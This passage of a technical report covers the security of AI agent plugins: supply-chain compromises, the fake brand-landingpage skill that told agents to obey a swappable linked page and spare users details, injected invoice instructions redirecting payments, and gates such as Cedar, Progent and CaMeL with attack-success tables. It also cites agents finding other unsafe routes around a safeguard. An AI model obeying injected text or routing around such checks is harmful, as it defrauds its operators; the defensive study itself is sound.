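A third case, from September 2026, involved dforge-mcp, an MCP server distributed as an npm package. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises an investigation by the security company CloudSEK. Someone used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes on 9 September, changed the release workflow to publish without supervision, and added a malicious line to the source code. The malicious version was the latest release for about 36 minutes. It installed quietly and ran its malware only when a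 user started the server.

Here too the attestation was valid, and it correctly recorded the attacker's commit. CloudSEK commented that "provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest."

The attackers entered TanStack's packages through the build and dforge-mcp through the source, so different controls apply:

| Control | TanStack | dforge-mcp |
|---|---|---|
| Check for a valid attestation | Passes | Passes |
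| Check for the expected repository and workflow | Passes | Passes |
| Build level 3 | Blocks the attack | No effect |
| Source attestation that requires a second reviewer | Probably no effect | Blocks the attack, unless the account can also remove the rule |
| Independent rebuild | Produces a clean package | Reproduces the malware |
| Alert | Packages published by failed runs | Change to the release workflow |

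Level 3 would not have helped with dforge-mcp, because a perfectly isolated build also turns malicious source code into a malicious package.

Source attestations, a newer part of SLSA, record who wrote a commit, whether the repository enforced its rules, and whether anyone reviewed the change. A user can then refuse packages built from unreviewed commits. That policy would have seriously hindered an attacker with a single stolen account. It would probably have made no difference in the TanStack attack, where the malicious code came from the cache and never entered the branch that the attestation named. The policy is also hard to apply to plugins, since many have only one author and nobody else to review commits.

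With independent rebuilding, another organisation builds the package from the same source code on its own machines. A rebuild of TanStack's packages would not have used the poisoned cache, so users who took their copies from the rebuilder would have been safe. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives the same bytes, anyone can also compare the two packages, and a difference shows that something is wrong. Many builds are not reproducible because they include details such as the time of the build.

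An alert would have been the easiest control to add. Both workflow runs that published malicious TanStack packages failed because the malware broke the project's tests. The workflow therefore skipped its normal publishing step, but the malicious code had already published the packages itself. SLSA estimates that an alert on packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. According to TanStack's own review, quoted by devtake, the project had no internal alerts and learned of the compromise from a third party. npm's rules then delayed the packages' removal because other packages depended on them, and they remained available for hours.

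An attacker who writes better malware can avoid failing the tests, so this alert would not work reliably in future. For cases like dforge-mcp, CloudSEK recommends an alert on any change to the conditions that start a release workflow. In dforge-mcp, that change came 14 minutes before the workflow could publish unattended. Neither alert helps a user who installs the package in the first few minutes after release, which is an argument for waiting a few days before accepting any new version.

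### Reviewed files with unreviewed links

The attestations in these cases at least described the package that users received. With skills, the reviewed package can stay the same while the agent's instructions change.

The security company AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to design a web page for the user's brand. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that AIR put the skill on a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. Every scanner that AIR tried rated the skill safe. AIR then changed a web page that the skill linked to, and agents that used the skill followed the new instructions, which were harmless and collected only the user's email address. By AIR's count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts.

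Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the file, which was still public in September. It tells the agent to consult a design tool's documentation, treat it as authoritative, install whatever is missing and spare the user the technical details. It contains no malicious code, and Hoppe points out that an honest author could have written all of these instructions. The only thing wrong was the documentation's address, which belonged to AIR rather than the tool's maker. A reviewer would have had to know the correct address to notice.

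The hash of this skill would have been the same before and after the attack, and so would every signature and attestation based on it, because provenance covers only the files in the package and the harmful text was on a linked page. An author can avoid the problem by including the documentation in the package, or by giving a hash of the linked page so that the runtime can reject a changed version. Few authors will provide a hash, because linking to documentation is useful mainly when the documentation can change. An operator can refuse skills from strangers that tell the agent to fetch and obey an outside page.

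An attacker can also take over a skill that people already use. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* summarises the company's earlier work on what it calls SkillJacking, in which hijacking 925 skills through their repositories affected 134,000 agents. A signature may not reveal such a takeover. If an attacker registers an account name the original author has given up, they can give a new repository the same name as the old one. Sigstore's certificates for GitHub builds also contain permanent ID numbers for the repository and its owner. These numbers would differ, but that helps only if the user's software compares them.

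All these counts come from AIR, which sells a marketplace and a filter for agent plugins and benefits from alarming numbers. Hoppe's examination confirms how the fake skill worked but not how many agents it reached. The attack would work the same way on one agent or a million, so the number of agents matters less than it may seem.

### Plugin4Shell and the missing check

The usual defence against a hijacked repository is pinning. A marketplace reviews a plugin at one commit and records that commit's hash in its catalogue, and agents are supposed to install exactly that commit. If someone later takes over the repository and adds malicious code, the new commit has a different hash, so agents should ignore it.

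On 17 September 2026 AIR announced that four widely used coding agents (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) requested a plugin's pinned commit but never verified that the code they received was that commit. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore deliver different code without the user clicking on anything, while the agent reported a normal installation at the pinned version.

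*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix. After fetching the plugin, the agent should check which commit it received and stop if the hash differs from the pin. A marketplace cannot do this check because the agent fetches the code itself. The marketplace can only make the attack harder, for example by restricting which code-hosting services it accepts.

AIR told all four makers in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared the company's account with the makers' public pages on 27 September:

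| Agent | Fix | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | The release notes do not mention it |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August | The changelog lists a change to verify plugin checkouts |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No relevant entry found |
| Gemini CLI | None planned, because Google is retiring it for most users | Google confirmed this to AIR on 4 August |

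Digital Matters found no security advisory about this from any of the four makers, and no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Anthropic confirmed its fix to AIR, but a company that relies on release notes to decide when to update would have had no reason to install version 2.1.179 promptly. GitHub's documentation for the Copilot command-line tool describes pinned plugins as immune to changes in the repository's branches, but AIR reports bypassing that protection.

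Koi and others had found malicious skills on public registries months before Plugin4Shell, so AIR exaggerates in calling it the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem. The flaw is still worse than an ordinary malicious skill in one respect, because it affected users who took the precautions the marketplaces recommend. A company could have reviewed a plugin, pinned the reviewed commit, and still received different code.

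Plugin4Shell also shows that the installer is part of the trusted base, because a correct hash in the catalogue protects users only if the installer checks the plugin it receives against that hash.

### What plugin registries do in late 2026

Pinning is the most common of these protections among plugin registries, though it is often optional. According to Anthropic's documentation, the owner of a Claude Code marketplace can pin a plugin to a branch, a tag or a commit. Only a commit fixes the content, since an author can move a branch or a tag. The documentation also lists zip files, npm packages and the output of a command run on the user's machine as plugin sources.

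A plugin's version number is a weaker control because the author chooses it and can attach it to any content. If the author sets one, users receive an update only when the number changes. Anthropic warns that when a command produces the plugin, the version number does not determine what the user gets.

Accounts of Claude Code's plugin system differ on whether plugins are pinned to a version. Red Hat (2026) writes that plugin updates have no version pinning or content hash, and that a user who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is on the default branch at that moment. Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial* describes two marketplaces run by Anthropic, an official one that the company curates and a community one with automated screening, and reports that the community catalogue pins every plugin to a commit. The two accounts are compatible if Red Hat means a marketplace whose owner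 has not pinned the plugins. A user who adds such a marketplace gets none of the protection that the community catalogue offers.

Signing is less advanced, and on ClawHub it was still a proposal in June 2026. MCP servers on npm can have level 2 provenance, but an agent does not necessarily check that provenance when it starts a server.

Some registries verify who a publisher is. The official MCP Registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, requires publishers to prove control of the GitHub account or web domain that appears in a server's name. This prevents a stranger from publishing under an established company's domain, but anyone can register a new domain with a trustworthy-sounding name. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes an extension in the Cursor code editor's marketplace that collected information about the user's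 machine and tried to open a hidden connection to it. A verified publisher name can help users avoid such an extension only if they know which publisher to expect.

Common standards may make signing easier. Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Vercel and the maker of Cursor published Agent Plugins 1.0 on 6 August. The specification defines a shared format for packaging skills and MCP configurations, so different registries can hash and sign the same kind of object. After the TanStack attack, GitHub, which owns npm, outlined a plan for staged publishing, with a review period before a new version becomes available.

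A small company is unlikely to check every attestation for every plugin and all its dependencies. Under SLSA, a verifier the company trusts can instead check all the evidence and sign a single result, called a verification summary. Plugin registries are well placed to provide these summaries because they already scan the plugins they list. The company would then depend on the registry's judgement and its signing key.

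### Origin and integrity, not behaviour

With all of these mechanisms in place, provenance guarantees that the installed package is identical to one that a particular build system produced from a particular commit. It does not guarantee anything about what the package does, so a plugin that steals passwords can have an attestation that is accurate in every field.

The identity guarantee holds unless someone breaks the hash function or the signature scheme, which is much less likely than any of the failures above. The origin guarantee depends on more assumptions. The build platform must isolate its builds, nobody else may control the author's account or token, and Sigstore's certificate authority must issue certificates only for genuine tokens. The user's software must also know which repository and workflow to expect and reject everything else.

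The guarantee covers one package at a time. If the invoice plugin's script used a TanStack library, an attestation for the plugin would not show whether the library was safe. At best it would list the library's exact version, so the company could look for evidence about that version. Red Hat describes the same problem at run time, when a skill calls a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server, although the user agreed only to install the skill.

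Most installers verify a package only once, when it arrives. After that, the files are in an ordinary folder where any program with the user's privileges can edit them, including another plugin or the agent itself. A runtime can detect such edits by hashing the folder each time it loads the plugin and comparing the result with the approved hash. For a skill with a few small files, this takes a fraction of a second. The runtime must keep the approved hash somewhere plugins cannot write to, or an attacker can change both the files and the hash.

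### Failures A, B and C

In failure A, the result depends on how the attacker released the malicious update. If they stole the author's npm password and uploaded the package from their own computer, they could not produce provenance from the plugin's repository, so a company that requires it would reject the update. If they poisoned the build, as with TanStack, the update would pass at level 2, but level 3 would have kept the malicious code out of the package. If they changed the source code through the author's account, or the author is the attacker, the update would have valid provenance at any level.

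Pinning to a commit blocks the update in all three situations if the agent verifies the pin. The company keeps running the old version until someone approves a new hash. This also delays security fixes, so eventually a person has to compare the two versions and decide whether to update. The comparison may be difficult. The malicious addition to dforge-mcp was one line in a 99-kilobyte file, and an attacker who uses a linked web page does not have to change the plugin at all.

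Provenance is also useful after a theft. Once researchers publish the hash of the bad version, the company can search its machines for that hash and learn which credentials to replace. The attestation identifies the commit, which helps the author establish when the attacker gained access.

In failure B, the plugin is genuine and passes every check. The hostile instruction arrives later, in an invoice, which is not part of the package. If suppliers signed their invoices, the company could reject a forged Keller Paper invoice, but a signed invoice from an approved supplier could still contain an injected instruction.

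Provenance does not prevent failure C either, because the model misreads the amount while using an intact plugin. Pinning the skill's version does make the error easier to study, because the company can run that version on the same invoice many times and count how often the amount is wrong. The count applies only to that version, so the company would have to repeat the test if the skill's instructions changed.

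## Runtime authorisation: deciding each action by rule

Even an intact plugin from an honest author can lead the model to write a harmful payment call. With runtime authorisation, before executing the call, the runtime sends the details to a policy engine, a separate program that applies the operator's rules and returns a decision. These rules can use facts that a schema can't, such as who is acting and how much the company has already paid today.

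A request to a policy engine usually has four parts. For a payment of 1,250.00 euros to Keller Paper, they could be:

| Part | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Who is acting | The company's invoice agent |
| Action | What the principal wants to do | pay |
| Resource | What the action affects | The supplier record for Keller Paper |
| Context | Other relevant facts | 1,250.00 euros, and 3,000.00 euros already paid today |

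Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells such a gate for agents. Its *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that the rules belong outside the model because a prompt injection can override instructions inside it. Checks in each tool's own code are harder to bypass, but an auditor has to find and read them in many places.

The engine's decision is reliable only if the facts it receives are accurate. The runtime should take the principal from a login and the day's total from the payment records, because a manipulated model could supply false values. The payee and the amount still come from the model, so the rules have to limit them.

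### A policy for the invoice plugin

The policy language behind AWS's gate is Cedar, which AWS developed and released as open source. Suppose the company wants to pay only approved suppliers, at most 2,000 euros at a time and 5,000 euros a day. In Cedar, with amounts in cents because its basic numbers are whole numbers, the policy could be:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"pay",
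  resource in PayeeGroup::"approved"
)
when {
  context.currency == "EUR" &&
  context.amount <= 200000 &&
  context.paidToday + context.amount <= 500000
};
```

The payment of 1,250 euros to Keller Paper satisfies every condition. The supplier is in the approved group, the amount is below 2,000 euros, and the day's total would rise from 3,000 to 4,250 euros. Cedar returns "allow", and the runtime sends the money.

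The next call is to pay Marsh Freight 900 euros. Marsh Freight is also an approved supplier and the amount is small, but the payment would bring the day's total to 5,150 euros, so the policy doesn't apply. Cedar denies any request that no policy permits. It stores no state between requests, so the runtime has to update paidToday after each payment.

A policy can also begin with "forbid", and one matching forbid policy overrides any number of permits. The company could use this to block payments to suppliers whose accounts are frozen. The block can fail, however, because Cedar ignores a policy that causes an error, as Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe in *How We Built Cedar*. If a supplier's record has no "frozen" field, a carelessly written forbid policy causes an error and the payment goes through. An error in a permit policy is safer, because it can only remove a permission.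 Cedar's validator can find such mistakes in advance if the operator describes the records' fields in a schema.

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an older and more general engine, which companies also use to control servers and networks. Its language is called Rego. As Open Policy Agent's documentation explains, a decision can be any structured data, so a policy can include a third answer:

```
package payments

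default decision := "deny"

within_limits if {
  input.payee in data.approved_payees
  input.currency == "EUR"
  input.amount <= 2000
}

decision := "allow" if {
  within_limits
  input.paid_today + input.amount <= 5000
}

decision := "ask" if {
  within_limits
  input.paid_today + input.amount > 5000
}
```

The engine returns the same answer as before for Keller Paper's payment. For Marsh Freight's, it now returns "ask", and the runtime shows the payment to a person. Cedar returns only allow or deny, so to get the same result, the runtime could send a second request for a separate action, such as "pay after approval".

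Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at AWS, found in *Cedar* that their language was 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on three example applications. The difference hardly matters for an agent that waits seconds for its model. Cedar's more useful advantage is that its policies are easier to analyse. The language has no general loops or side effects, so a solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, can compare two sets of policies over all possible requests. This took 75 milliseconds on average in the paper's tests.

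Such comparisons catch changes that people misread. In one of AWS's examples, a shop allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products, and someone adds a condition to the exception so that it covers only orders above 200 items. The new policy allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old one refused, even though the extra condition makes it look stricter. For the invoice plugin, the solver could show whether an edited policy permits any payment that the old one refused.

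### What Cedar's proofs cover

Cedar's developers modelled the language in Lean, a programming language with computer-checked mathematical proofs. They proved that Cedar always denies a request that satisfies a forbid policy, that it denies a request unless some policy permits it, and that the order of the policies does not affect the decision. They also proved that every evaluation ends, that Cedar can safely skip policies irrelevant to a request, and that a policy accepted by the validator never causes a type error.

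These proofs apply to the Lean model, which has about 1,700 lines. The production program is about 15,700 lines of Rust, and no proof connects the two. Disselkoen and colleagues instead run both on millions of random policies and requests and compare the answers. Each test runs for six hours a day. By 2024, this and related random testing had found 21 bugs, and work on the proofs had found four more. Six of the 21 were in the code that reads policy text and writes it back out, which the Lean model doesn't cover.

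There is therefore strong evidence, but no proof, that the production evaluator follows its specification. For most companies, the evaluator is probably the least worrying part of the system. The proofs don't show whether a policy is the right one. If the operator types one zero too many in the payment limit, Cedar will follow the policy and permit a single payment of up to 5,000 euros, the whole day's allowance.

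### Delegated access in MCP

The policies above run on the company's side. If the payment tool belongs to a bank's MCP server, the bank also needs to know what the user has allowed the agent to do. MCP uses OAuth for this, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access without sharing a password:

1. The agent's software contacts the bank's server without permission. The server refuses and indicates which scopes (named permissions, such as "payments:write") the request needs.
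2. The user logs in at an authorisation server, which may belong to the bank or to another organisation, and agrees to those scopes.
3. The authorisation server issues an access token for this one MCP server.
4. The agent's software attaches the token to every request, and the bank's server checks that the token is valid, was issued for this server and includes the right scope.

If a later request needs another scope, the server refuses it and identifies the missing scope. The agent's software can then prompt the user to approve a new token that combines the old and new scopes. Combining them spares the user from granting the same permission twice, but tends to increase the agent's access during a long task.

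The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification forbids servers to accept tokens meant for others or to pass them on. Without this rule, a hostile currency converter could take the agent's token and try to use it at the bank. But authorisation in MCP is optional, and local servers that communicate with the agent through standard input and output should take credentials from their environment instead.

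Scopes are also coarse, so a token with "payments:write" could cover any payee and any amount. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the server still applies its local policy after checking the token. The bank could add a payment limit to that policy.

The protocol release of 28 July 2026 requires clients to check any issuer name that comes with a login code before they exchange the code for a token. The check prevents mix-up attacks, in which a client that deals with many authorisation servers sends one server's code to another that an attacker controls. Authorisation servers "should" include the name but don't yet have to. The release also requires clients to keep the credentials from each authorisation server separate. Automatic registration of new clients still works, but the Model Context Protocol project has deprecated it in favour of descriptions that each client publishes at a web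 address.

The release also requires web requests to carry the method and the tool's name in their headers, so that a gateway can authorise calls without reading the message body. Model Context Protocol servers must reject a request whose headers and body disagree, because otherwise a client could label a payment as a search. The headers named in the release don't contain the payee or the amount, so a gateway that reads only these headers can block the pay tool entirely but can't enforce the 2,000-euro limit.

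### The confused deputy

A valid token shows that the agent may act for the user, but not that the user wanted a particular action. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone else tricks it into using its legitimate rights. In the classic example, a compiler has permission to update a billing file. A user without that permission gives the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrites it.

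An MCP proxy server may connect many clients to one outside service, using the same ID each time. Once a user has agreed to the proxy's access, the service may skip the consent screen on later visits. An attacker can exploit this by registering a client with the proxy and sending the user a link that starts a login. The service recognises the proxy and skips the screen, and the login code goes to the attacker, who can exchange it for a token. MCP's *security considerations* therefore require such a proxy to get the user's consent separately for each newly registered client.

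Failure B follows the same pattern. The agent has permission to call the pay tool, and the sender of the invoice misuses that permission. Better login procedures can't prevent this, because the agent is the company's own. A rule about approved payees helps by narrowing the permission. The decision can also be made to depend on where the payee's name came from.

### Policies for each task

One fixed policy suits an agent that only pays invoices. An assistant that handles email, travel and banking needs different permissions for each task, and few users would write a new policy every time. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the policy from the user's request, before the agent has seen any outside data. The policy lists the tool calls that the task should need, and ordinary software blocks any call that isn't on the list.

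Suppose a user asks the agent to do what Alice's latest email says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes additional permissions. A solver compares the old and new policies. If P is the current policy, P′ the proposed one and A(P) the set of all calls that P allows, the software applies the change automatically only when

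A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The model can change the policy without approval only if the new policy allows no call that the old one blocked. For example, once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model can restrict messages to that name. If a later email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker, the model may follow it and propose a policy that permits the forwarding, but the solver will detect that this expands the agent's permissions, so the change will need approval.

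Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, which hides hostile instructions in the data that agents read during everyday tasks, and on the similar Agent Security Bench (ASB). The software approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user.

| Benchmark and agent model | Attack success without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o, first policy only | 39.9% | 2.5% |
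| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

With GPT-4o, the agent completed about as many tasks as before on both benchmarks. With other models, task completion in the absence of an attack fell only slightly, if at all. The models are now old, and the results for Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that the gate adds less protection when the model is better. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones. This is a concern for plugins because strangers choose their names.

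*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's updates depend on a language model recognising malicious instructions in tool results. The solver addresses much of this problem if someone reviews the expansions. But even a change that only removes permissions can help an attacker. In the Slack example, the earlier policy allowed messages to anyone. An attacker who controlled the result of the name lookup could get the model to restrict messages to the attacker's name, and the solver would accept this as a reduction.

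Other evidence on task completion is much less encouraging. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of agents that carry out transactions. A safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues rate most of the evidence in the field as very weak. Even so, an operator should measure both how many calls the gate blocks and how many tasks the agent completes within the rules.

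### Who writes the rules, and how often they are wrong

Security staff can write the policies by hand, which works well for a few stable rules like the invoice limits. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a shortcut in which an administrator writes the rules in ordinary language and a model translates them into Cedar. AWS then checks that the policy refers to real tools and fields. A solver looks for conditions that can never be true and for policies that allow or deny everything.

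These checks catch many mistakes, such as a rule that requires a customer to be both a gold and a platinum member, but they can't catch a plausible rule that differs from what the administrator meant. If the model turns "up to 2,000 euros a day" into a limit of 2,000 euros per payment, the policy is consistent but allows several payments that together exceed the daily limit.

AWS says that the checks significantly improve accuracy but gives no error rate, and Shi and colleagues measure successful attacks instead of incorrect policies. Dantas and colleagues cite the closest figure, from a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of a model's translations into a formal planning language kept their original meaning. A planning problem is much harder to describe than a payment limit, so access policies are probably right more often. It would still be unwise to use a generated policy without testing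 it on a few payments that it should refuse.

### When to ask a person

Asking a person for approval is useful when the rules can't settle a case, such as the first invoice from a new supplier. But people get tired of being asked. AWS calls this approval fatigue, and Metere writes that operators under load "rubber-stamp every prompt". Both claims are plausible, though neither source measures how often people approve requests or how many harmful ones they miss.

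Shi and colleagues offer indirect evidence. On AgentDojo, attack success was 1.0% with a simulated user who accepted every expansion, and 0% with a reviewer assumed to be careful. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions. The small difference suggests that most of the protection came from the rules and relatively little from the reviewer. The results don't show how an actual employee would respond after many prompts in one day.

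Metere proposes to reduce the number of prompts by asking only about irreversible effects, which the runtime can't undo by itself. It can hold a file change in memory and discard it if something goes wrong, but it can't take back an email, a payment or the deletion of a file on someone else's server. For these actions, the need for a prompt depends on how thoroughly someone has verified the plugin:

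| Verification level | Basis | Irreversible calls |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | A person decides each one |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches for its list of capabilities | No prompt for capabilities on the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed tests with agents that attempt destructive actions | As above, and the runtime ends the session if its log and the actual changes disagree |
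| Formal | A tool has proved that the skill stays within its declared capabilities | As for "tested" |

The operator sets the level before the session starts, and the agent can't raise it. If a prompt gets no answer in time, the runtime denies the request.

The scheme makes sense against malicious plugins but works badly for failure B, where the attacker misuses a genuine one. Metere's basic list of capabilities describes a payment by its currency and amount, but not its payee. If a signer vouches for the invoice plugin, the runtime could pay the attacker without anyone's approval, as long as the amount is within the declared range. Metere intends the list to be extended, and an operator should add the payee. The company still needs a rule about how the agent uses a plugin's permissions, even after verification has shown that the plugin deserves them.

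MCP servers can also ask for confirmation during a call, with a question such as "Delete 3 files?". A hostile server can omit the question or word it misleadingly, so these confirmations can't replace a prompt from the company's own runtime. That prompt should show the payee, account and amount from the pending call, because an injected instruction could influence any explanation the model adds.

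### The guarantee, and ways around it

Runtime authorisation guarantees that no request sent through the gate is carried out if it violates the policy. Ordinary software checks each action before it happens, and the result doesn't depend on what the model has read or how it was persuaded. The guarantee assumes that the policy engine works correctly and receives true facts, and that the runtime enforces its decisions. It also requires that neither the agent nor its plugins can edit the policy or the list of approved suppliers.

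Some effects, such as those of a skill's own script, bypass the gate unless a sandbox forces the script through the runtime. AWS's policies apply only to traffic through its gateway. Progent's proxy version is easy to install but can't control tools built into the agent. Neither system checks what the agent tells its user, so an injected instruction could still make the agent recommend a fraudulent supplier.

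Metere describes a way to detect a bypass after it happens. The runtime compares the actual changes with its log of approved and completed actions, and each change must match exactly one entry. For payments, the company could compare its bank statement with the gate's log. In 27,000 simulated runs, the method caught every planted fault and raised no false alarms. This is unsurprising, because the comparison is designed to find exactly those types of fault. Metere acknowledges that the method misses wrong content sent to the right target, and data that an agent reads and secretly transmits.

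A permitted call can also serve a harmful purpose. Shi and colleagues removed two AgentDojo attacks from their test because the attacks only persuade the agent to book a different, equally legitimate hotel. No rule about the booking tool could distinguish that booking from one the user would want. Similarly, an approved supplier can send an invoice for paper it never delivered.

Harmless calls can add up to a harmful sequence. The daily total prevents an attacker from splitting 10,000 euros into five payments on one day, but not from spreading them over a week. An agent that is allowed to read contracts and email suppliers could also email one supplier's contract to another. Dantas and colleagues note that the guarantees of current runtime monitors cover only single steps or short sequences.

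Finally, the facts can change between the check and the action. Suppose the company has paid 3,000 euros today and two calls for 1,500 euros each arrive at once. The engine adds each call to the old total, gets 4,500 both times and allows both, which brings the actual total to 6,000. To prevent this, the runtime must handle one payment at a time or reserve the money in the same step as the check. Human approval makes the problem worse because it can take hours. If someone changes Keller Paper's account number in the meantime, the runtime should reject the old approval.

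### The three failures at the gate

In failure A, the gate receives only a request to run the plugin's script, as it did before the update. The policy has to allow this request for the plugin to fetch exchange rates. The theft would fail if the script had to request each file and connection from the runtime, or if the attacker relied on the model to read the credentials through an ordinary tool call, but neither is the case in failure A.

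In failure B, the new payee isn't in the approved group, so the engine denies the payment however convincing the injected text was, and leaves a record that someone can investigate. The agent may then try another way to make the payment. If it also has a tool for adding suppliers, the injected text could lead it to approve the attacker first, so the policy should leave that action to a person. As with a schema's list of payees, the runtime must look up the account number itself, and an approved supplier could still use a hostile invoice to redirect someone else's payment.

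In failure C, 125,000 euros is far above the limit of 2,000, and the engine denies the payment. As with a schema's maximum, the same error on a small enough invoice still passes. The company can close most of this gap by giving the engine one more fact, the amount of the original purchase order:

```
context.amount <= context.orderAmount
```

The order amount has to come from the accounting system, not the model, which might make the same mistake twice. Invoices without an order, such as an electricity bill, would still need a person or a tighter limit.

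## Authorisation that tracks where data came from

The policy rules described so far can't stop an approved supplier from redirecting another supplier's payment with a malicious invoice. The resulting call looks exactly like a legitimate one, so the gate also has to check where each argument came from.

Information-flow control tracks where data came from. The runtime labels each piece of data on arrival, computes a new label whenever data mix, and checks the labels before it executes a call. Computer scientists developed the method for ordinary programs in the 1970s.

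### Labels and how they combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply two kinds of label to agents. An integrity label marks a value as trusted (T) or, if an outsider could have influenced it, untrusted (U). A confidentiality label marks it as public (L) or secret (H). A value derived from several others gets the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is always the more restrictive one:

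T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H

Labels can also be sets of people. When a text is made from x and y, the runtime takes the union of their possible writers, because anyone in either set could have influenced the text. It takes the intersection of their permitted readers, because only someone allowed to read both x and y should be allowed to read the text.

Nobody can say which part of a language model's input influenced which word of its output, so the safe rule is to label everything the model writes with the join of the labels on everything it has read.

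Two policies then cover most attacks. A call with serious consequences, such as a payment, requires a trusted label on the decision to make the call and on every argument. A call that sends data requires that every recipient be allowed to read it.

In failure B, the user's request to pay today's invoices is trusted, so the model's call to open an invoice is trusted too. The invoice is untrusted. Once the model has read it, everything the model writes has the label T ⊔ U = U, including the call that pays the attacker, so the gate blocks that call. The gate would block payment of a legitimate invoice for the same reason. Costa and colleagues found that an ordinary agent using GPT-4o completed 98.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks without the policies and 37.5% with them. More useful designs keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions.

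### CaMeL plans before it reads

The software developer Simon Willison proposed such a separation in 2023. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, one model can use tools but never reads outside data, and a second, quarantined model reads the data but has no tools. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, turns this idea into a working system. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains its design:

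1. A planner model sees the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program. Where the program has to make sense of outside text, it asks the quarantined model for a value of a given type.
3. The interpreter records which values each variable depends on and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments against a policy. If the check fails, it can ask the user or block the call.

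For the invoice plugin, the program could be:

```python
invoice = read_invoice("today/0417.pdf")
payee   = ask_quarantined("Who should be paid?", invoice, str)
amount  = ask_quarantined("What is the total?", invoice, float)
pay(payee, amount, "EUR")
```

Suppose the invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay Northgate Ltd instead and to email Northgate the supplier list. The planner wrote the program without seeing this instruction, so the program contains no email call, and nothing in the invoice can add one. But the quarantined model can still follow the payment instruction and return "Northgate Ltd" as the payee.

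CaMeL's developers pointed out that separating the models, as Willison's original design does, protects the sequence of steps but not the values that pass through them. CaMeL's interpreter closes this gap by recording that the payee depends on the invoice, so a policy can block payment to a recipient named only in untrusted text.

### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for these defences, contains 97 everyday tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, Slack and a travel service. Each setting has its own attacker goals, 35 in all. Pairing every task with every attacker goal from the same setting gives 949 attacked runs, though some studies use a smaller set of 629. Software checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

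In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. They switched off CaMeL's policies, so the results show the effect of separating the models. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL in every agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
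| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The newer models resisted nearly all of these attacks by themselves. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean it is immune, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and a real attacker can adapt.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tests what the policies add by running CaMeL on the banking tasks with policy checks off and on. The totals differ because some attacked runs did not finish.

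| Model | Policy checks | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

In the benchmark, the policies cut the number of completed tasks by almost half and stopped only a handful of attacks, but these results understate their value for a payment plugin. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 pairs of banking task and attack, and in 97 of them the attack needs a step that the plan for the user's task would never contain. Separating the models is normally enough to stop those attacks. But a plan for paying an invoice always contains a payment call, so an attacker only has to change the call's arguments, and the policies are the only part of CaMeL that can stop that.

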